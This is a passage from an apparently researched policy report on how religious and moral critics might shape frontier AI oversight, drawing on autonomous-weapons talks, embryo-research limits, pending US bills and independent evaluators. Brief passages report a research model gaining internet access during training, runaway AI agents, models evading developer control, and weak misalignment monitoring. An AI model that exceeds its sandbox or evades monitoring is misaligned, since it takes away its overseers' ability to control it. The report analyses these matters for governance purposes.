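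The encyclical itself is a better reply. Leo attacked the concentration of power in a few private companies and asked for outside regulation of their work while a founder of one of them sat beside him. If the invitation was meant to keep him silent, it failed. Anthropic still gained something, because a company that welcomes criticism in public looks more trustworthy than one that stays away, and doing so commits it to nothing.

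A few days later, on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would "likely be a good thing". Its stated reason was that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human help, which AI safety researchers had worried about for years. The company may therefore have reached this view independently of the Pope's plea to slow down.

### Autonomous weapons

The campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons is a harder test of moral critics' influence than any general statement on AI, because its request is specific, the Holy See has supported it for more than a decade, and governments have had plenty of time to respond. Campaigners define an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without a person deciding on each attack.

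Human Rights Watch published a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons on 19 November 2012, and the following spring a group of organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Two days after the report, the US defence department issued a directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The department must have been working on the directive for months, so it should not count as a win for the campaign. The directive also allowed autonomous weapons, subject to review by senior officials.

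Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that limits arms such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. The Holy See is only an observer at the UN, but it is a full party to this convention and has argued there for a binding ban. The parties decide by consensus, so any military power can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement by 2026. The draft would ban autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully and regulate the others. In September 2025, 42 states said it was good enough to begin negotiations.

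Most governments support the effort, at least when a vote has few consequences for them. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly backed further work by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Russia and the United States voted against it. The United States, whose support mattered most to the campaign, had voted for similar resolutions in the two previous years.

In 1995 members of the same convention banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had put them into general use. Armies could do without those lasers because they had other ways of disabling an enemy. Autonomy is much harder to give up, because a drone that can finish an attack alone can still do so after jamming cuts its link to the pilot. The war in Ukraine has made this a practical matter for both sides.

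Supporters of a treaty could leave Geneva and negotiate without the countries that object. Opponents of landmines did so in 1997, and most countries joined their treaty, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. Five European countries near Russia decided to leave it in 2025 because they wanted mines for their defence. The treaty held for almost thirty years in places where governments did not expect to need mines.

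Company rules have been no more durable. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and more than a thousand academics supported them. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons. In February 2025 it removed that promise from its principles. The campaigners had changed the written policy of a leading AI company, which the Rome Call is not known to have done, but the company was free to reverse the change.

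In his October address Leo urged the states due to meet in Geneva in November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons. The experts' mandate covered only the elements of an agreement, so at best the meeting could open the way to negotiations. The Holy See had been asking for a treaty since the talks began, and the UN secretary-general had asked for one to be finished by 2026. In early December 2026 there was still no treaty.

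## What moral critics could realistically do for frontier AI oversight

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years without agreeing on a treaty, and frontier AI is changing much faster than weapons law. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei compares AI and politics to the hobbits and Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. Churches and ethics commissions are seldom quicker than legislatures, so they need to choose their methods carefully.

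### How frontier AI differs from embryo research

Opponents of embryo research could slow American science by withholding grants, the method that worked best in Washington. That method won't work on frontier AI companies, which don't need grants because private investors fund them. The Associated Press put Anthropic's share sale in November 2026 at about $81 billion, more than 450 times what President Bush's administration had spent on embryonic stem cell lines by mid-2007.

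It helps critics that only a few companies develop frontier AI. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that, at that scale, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. These companies, with their enormous data centres, would also be easier for a regulator to find than He Jiankui's project, which went unnoticed in Shenzhen.

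The speed of AI progress mostly makes moral critics' work harder. Britain took six years to turn the Warnock committee's limit into law, and laboratories could not reach the limit for another 26. By Amodei's account, AI models took only four years to go from barely being able to program to writing most of the leading AI companies' code. A limit based on what models can do today could be out of date before legislators vote on it.

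In the embryo debates, a fairly small number of infertile couples and families with inherited diseases usually prevailed over the churches. AI has many more beneficiaries, with over a billion users, and its developers already make the patients' argument. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) mentions a father who died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Critics who ask for delay will have to answer that argument, as the Anglicans who wanted more safety research had to in 2015. This time, some of the most sympathetic witnesses are on the critics' side, such as parents who blame a chatbot for a child's death.

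Secrecy is probably the biggest obstacle for moral critics of frontier AI. The Warnock committee could learn its embryology in a few meetings because scientists had published it, and anyone with a textbook could check when the primitive streak appears. But AI companies hold most of the evidence about what their models can do and what went wrong in training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of this evidence is kept back because it would be useful to malicious people, and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive.

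Finally, insiders are asking for limits. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Amodei wrote that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". Critics therefore no longer have to prove that the worry is respectable. But insiders who start a debate can also set its scope, as happened in the closest precedent. Berg and his colleagues asked for a pause in 1974, kept the Asilomar meeting to biological hazards, and ended up with rules run by the agency that funded them.

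### Asking for an inquiry, and for a reply

The religious secretaries succeeded in 1980 because a commission with staff and a budget could add their question to its list. The United States has no such ethics commission now, but congressional committees can hold hearings and demand documents. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, and critics will have to compete for the committees' attention. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) expect many more hearings and subpoenas about the chipmaker Nvidia alone.

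A good request would be narrow enough for officials to check whether anyone was already dealing with it. For example, critics could ask a committee to find out who decides how much risk of catastrophe a new model may carry, and on what grounds. The committee could ask each company that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Before then, critics could ask that the standards require auditors to publish their findings.

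A lasting ethics commission would need a law. The FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, now before Congress or in draft, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI draft would also let CAISI, the department's existing AI testing centre, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. Tests can measure that growth, but someone has to choose the limits. An ethics commission could advise on that choice, and the law could require the commerce secretary to respond.

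Agencies had about eight months in all to answer the President's Commission, which would be far too slow for AI. A 30-day deadline would be more sensible, and the commission should stay open long enough to read the reply.

### Finding votes in Congress

Congress can draft AI bills quickly, but getting a vote on them is harder. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the FRONTIER Act went from discussion draft to introduced bill in seven weeks in the summer of 2026. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found three Senate proposals, none with a timetable. Bernie Sanders, on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence, and the other two proposals came from Republicans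 John Kennedy and Josh Hawley.

Enoch Powell had a majority of 172 and still lost his bill because he ran out of parliamentary time. Churches with members in every district could do more by pressing party leaders to set a date for a vote than by collecting further endorsements. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were already pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill.

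In September a coalition ranging from Common Cause and Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies sent the Senate's leaders a letter with requests that legislators could put straight into a bill. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a lobbying group, published the letter (ARI, 2026). The coalition wanted government to set binding safety standards, independent auditors to inspect every advanced AI developer, and states to keep the right to go further.

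The three bills that followed meet some of these requests. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. FRONTIER has no binding federal standards, MONITOR would require approval before release, and SAFE AI would place government testers inside the companies and hold models to official safety standards. It's hard to credit the letter with any of this, because public alarm over runaway AI agents that summer gave legislators plenty of reason to act, and some of the drafting must have started earlier.

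Whether the bills work could depend on how soon they take effect and whether the government has enough testers. Most of SAFE AI would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. The Institute for Security and Technology warned in June that a rule making release depend on a government test constrains developers only as far as CAISI has the capacity to run the tests. Critics without technical training can lobby for a shorter delay and a bigger testing budget.

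A licensing law such as MONITOR would also give critics a point of influence they have lacked, because every new model would need official permission. The budget rider on heritable gene editing works because nobody can lawfully run a trial without the FDA's permission. If models needed federal approval, Congress could attach conditions to that approval in each annual budget. But opponents of regulation could use the same budget to underfund the regulator.

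### Investors, buyers and courts

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, the day after the US Catholic bishops approved their investment guidelines. Church funds now have to decide whether to buy. Staying out will hardly affect a company that can raise $81 billion, so asking questions as an owner looks more useful. Small shareholders in American companies have long had to hold their shares for at least a year before filing a resolution. If that rule stands, shareholders who bought in November can't file one until late 2027.

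Investors may not dislike caution as much as executives fear. On 30 November Anthropic announced a waiting period before its new models can help build their successors. It also said it had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model) for its next release (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Its share price rose by about 8 per cent in early trading (Parekh 2026, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*), though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

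Public buyers have more influence than small shareholders because they can set conditions. For decades, the NIH applied its gene therapy rules as conditions on grants rather than as regulations. A state government, school district or hospital group could refuse to buy AI from any company that doesn't publish its outside evaluations and report serious incidents promptly. But whoever holds office controls the government's buying power, and the Trump administration used it against Anthropic for refusing to give the military unrestricted use of its AI.

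Lawsuits look more promising than they did for embryos, because AI can harm people who are able to sue. Churches that run hospitals and schools could sue if an AI agent broke into their records. SAFE AI would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Amodei opposes weakening the ordinary law of negligence, in a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's precautions are still badly inadequate, agrees but adds that liability alone isn't enough.

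One reason is that judges compensate past harm, whereas critics mostly fear a disaster that no court could remedy. Judges also answer narrow questions, as Rifkin found. A licensing law might help here too, since courts can usually review a federal agency's approvals.

### Users, employees and other governments

Churches have little hope of changing how a billion people use AI. Most American Catholics ignored the rules on contraception and IVF, where the benefit was personal and the harm hard to see. Asking a chatbot for help is similar in both respects. Churches have done better inside institutions they own, where they could adopt and enforce a rule that no AI may make the final decision on a patient's care or a family's welfare claim.

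Moral critics have a better audience in the few thousand people who build frontier models than in the billion who use them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then became much more interested in the practices. Mowshowitz suspects that some recruits name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even so, skilled staff are scarce, and Google's employees got a weapons contract dropped in 2018. A priest or rabbi in Silicon Valley who helps an engineer decide what work to refuse may have more effect than a statement to the whole industry. Churches could also support employees who lose their jobs for reporting dangers.

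Treaties look like the weakest option. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that international AI meetings have turned from safety towards sovereignty and investment. The cloning negotiations showed that supporters who insist on everything can end up without a treaty. A modest agreement would be easier to reach, and Amodei's November essay mentions that the White House has taken steps towards one, a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The Holy See has diplomats in most capitals and could ask other governments to join.

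### Three AI limits compared with the 14-day rule

The comparison below is this report's own analysis. The 14-day rule lasted partly because inspectors could count the days, the reason for the limit didn't depend on laboratory equipment, scientists gave up little at first, and a regulator with a lay majority enforced it. The table applies these four features to three limits that developers or governments have proposed or already use.

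| Feature of the 14-day rule | Wait before a much stronger model helps build the next | No live internet access in frontier training | Computing threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Partly, because the starting day is open to dispute | Yes, but only from inside the company | Mostly, from records of chips and running time |
| Reason survives better technology | Partly | Yes | No |
| Costs little at first | No | Probably | Yes if it triggers duties, no if it caps size |
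| Outside enforcement | Proposed | None | Some, in Europe and California |

Amodei proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days, meant to stop AI from improving itself faster than people can follow. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself and, separately, delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. If a company produced a much stronger model every six months, the legal wait would take up a third to a half of the time between models, and Anthropic's about a thirteenth. The gap suggests how much a company expects to lose by waiting when its competitors don't.

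Embryologists can count days from fertilisation, but a company can argue about when a model is finished or whether it counts as "much stronger". It could also improve a model in many small steps, none of which would start the count. Embryo models escaped the 14-day rule in much the same way.

The wait also ends with the model being put to use, whatever the tests have found. Under the 1990 Act, scientists must stop at 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first. A similar clause could make the wait last 90 days or until outside evaluators have published their findings, whichever comes later, and let a regulator block the model's use.

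**No internet access during training.** OpenAI paused training of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026 after a research model gained limited internet access. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published that November, says that frontier training now runs without live access. A model in the middle of training may do things its developers haven't seen before, so it shouldn't be able to reach strangers' computers. This reason gets stronger as models improve. The rule started as a professional practice, as did the 14-day limit on embryo research, which Parliament later wrote into law.

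The rule is weak because it restricts so little. It protects outsiders only during training, since customers connect finished models to the internet every day, and it would do almost nothing for people who object to building superintelligence at all. Smajdor complained that the 14-day rule reassured the public without constraining anyone, and the same complaint would apply here. Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons, and OpenAI could drop this one too unless a law requires it.

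The EU presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, and California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. The arithmetic is easy to check. Ten thousand chips, each doing a thousand trillion calculations a second, would take about 116 days to reach California's threshold.

But nothing about a model changes when it passes that figure. Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of the same computation, so a fixed threshold exempts stronger models every year. The Warnock committee's civil servants warned against a cut-off that depended on technique, and a computation threshold does. Some drafters have also used revenue. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, reports that an earlier federal draft covered only developers with revenue above $50 million. Revenue indicates whether a developer can afford the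 paperwork, but it has little to do with how dangerous its models are.

A computing threshold is a reasonable way to decide which companies the other rules cover. The internet rule is the closest match to the 14-day limit and could become law soonest. The wait resembles that limit least, but moral critics should care about it most, because it sets how much speed society will give up for safety.

### The case for leaving it to technical evaluators

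All three limits depend on somebody seeing what happens inside the companies, and many people in the field think only specialists can do that. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, provided some good evidence for this view in October 2026.

Anthropic reported that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, the pursuit of aims their developers didn't intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from the internal version of that report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that appeared only in the internal version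 led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

A bishop or philosopher could not have discovered this from the public report, and even with the private version, few would have known which examples mattered. Clergy who don't understand a monitoring system could easily demand the wrong thing, as some signers of the 1983 resolution nearly did when they opposed cures along with heritable changes.

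The technical evaluators have limits too. METR's reviewers weren't confident that their own methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a second inquiry published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

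Anthropic's public and private accounts also didn't quite agree. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic said it was plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models carried little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

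Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their conclusions so that other scientists can judge it. Cotra writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, and that companies' claims are still too vague to verify. Cotra adds that outside scientists could suffer from a catastrophe but would gain much less than company staff from going faster, so involving them would probably lead the industry to strike a different balance between safety and speed.

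### Why measurement can't settle what is acceptable

Cotra concedes in her last point that part of the question isn't technical. Suppose evaluators all agreed that a new model carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident killing a million people. The expected toll would be 100 deaths, a small fraction of the nearly 40,000 people who die on American roads each year. A government could still reasonably refuse to allow the model, because the people at risk never agreed to it and most of the profit would go to somebody else. It could also accept the risk for the sake of new medicines. More testing would improve the estimate but wouldn't settle which choice to make.

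Companies and legislators already make such choices, often without discussing them. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Laboratory work can't determine whether the threshold should be 50 people or five, or whether widespread job losses should count. Legislators had already made similar choices in California's AI laws, whose language the draft follows.

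Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. Moral critics are entitled to ask how small that is and who decides.

Moral critics aren't experts on how much risk to accept, and Warnock denied that moral experts exist. They can claim a part in the decision because of the people they speak for and because they have no stake in the companies. Elected politicians should take the final decision. In a workable division, evaluators would estimate the risk, a mainly lay body would recommend how much to accept before the results arrive, and a minister would answer to Congress or Parliament for the choice. That order matters because once a company has spent billions on a model, there will be strong pressure to call its risk acceptable.

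### Capture and party politics

Regulatory capture means that the companies a regulator oversees come to control it. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the phrase about Amodei's November plan, according to Axios. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with the September essay that commercial competition is dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A leading company may not mind rules that slow everyone down.

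Anthropic's draft bill partly supports the charge. It would override some state laws, limit when the government can act, and let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the fee doesn't depend on the result. In November, Amodei said states should be free to go further in most areas, and asked for powers that would restrict Anthropic too. Critics can support those powers without trusting Anthropic's motives, as long as someone outside the industry drafts the details.

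The evaluators face a similar charge. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has about 35 employees and says that some have strong social ties to staff at AI companies, which Gyges considers the most serious problem. It refuses the companies' cash but accepts valuable free use of their models for research, and Gyges traces some of its funding to donors who have invested in Anthropic. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss a government inspector, Anthropic can also withdraw METR's access at any time.

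In October METR's reviewers criticised Anthropic's report in plain terms, and Anthropic removed nothing, although it could have vetoed the review. METR also disclosed the heavy redactions in November. This shows that the evaluators are willing to criticise, but not that they could carry on if a company objected. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve for an evaluator that needs the company's permission to work inside it, however honest its staff.

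Moral critics could also be captured. Companies can offer them meetings, early drafts and confidential briefings, and a bishop who has promised secrecy can't warn anyone about what he learned. According to Littoz-Monnet, EU officials used ethics advisers to keep disputes away from the public, and a lay body on AI risk could be used the same way.

Party politics is a more immediate danger. AI doesn't yet divide Congress the way abortion does, but the signs are mixed. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats behind the original FRONTIER Act in July. Obernolte, a Republican, has not formally joined the revised version, though Lori Trahan, the Democrat who leads it, says they are still talking. SAFE AI, outlined in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,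 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy.

From January a Democratic Congress will face a Republican president who can veto its bills, and both parties are already preparing their messages on AI for the 2028 presidential election. Churches that openly allied with parties generally fared badly as a result. A church coalition could endorse only AI bills with sponsors from both parties. It would have to pass up some good bills, but Republicans in particular would have a reason to sign on.

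### What critics would need

Critics first need access to evidence, though not to all of it. Someone they trust should be able to read the private risk reports and say publicly whether the published version gives a fair picture. METR already has a version of this right, since it may disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. A law could give the same right to a few representatives of the public, with the same duty to protect real secrets.

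They would also need technical staff of their own. The President's Commission had full-time researchers, and the Warnock committee had McLaren. The three academics who advise the US bishops' task force are a start, but a part-time panel can't keep up with companies that change their models every few months. Several churches could share a team of five or ten people who have worked on frontier models, to explain what a finding means and which requests are feasible.

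With a forum, officials would have to answer critics' advice. The best place for one is beside the new Commerce Department regulator, established by whichever of the three bills passes. Most of its members would come from outside the industry, as on the HFEA. If Congress passes nothing, critics can set up a forum themselves. British scientists set up a licensing authority with no legal powers in 1985, five years before Parliament created a statutory one, and the Nuffield Council has influenced British policy for decades without any official status.

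Funding for this work should not come from AI companies, their large shareholders or a government that can close the body when it becomes inconvenient, as happened to the Ethics Advisory Board in 1980. Unlike most technical evaluators, churches can pay a small staff from their members' donations, provided they are willing to keep paying after the public loses interest.
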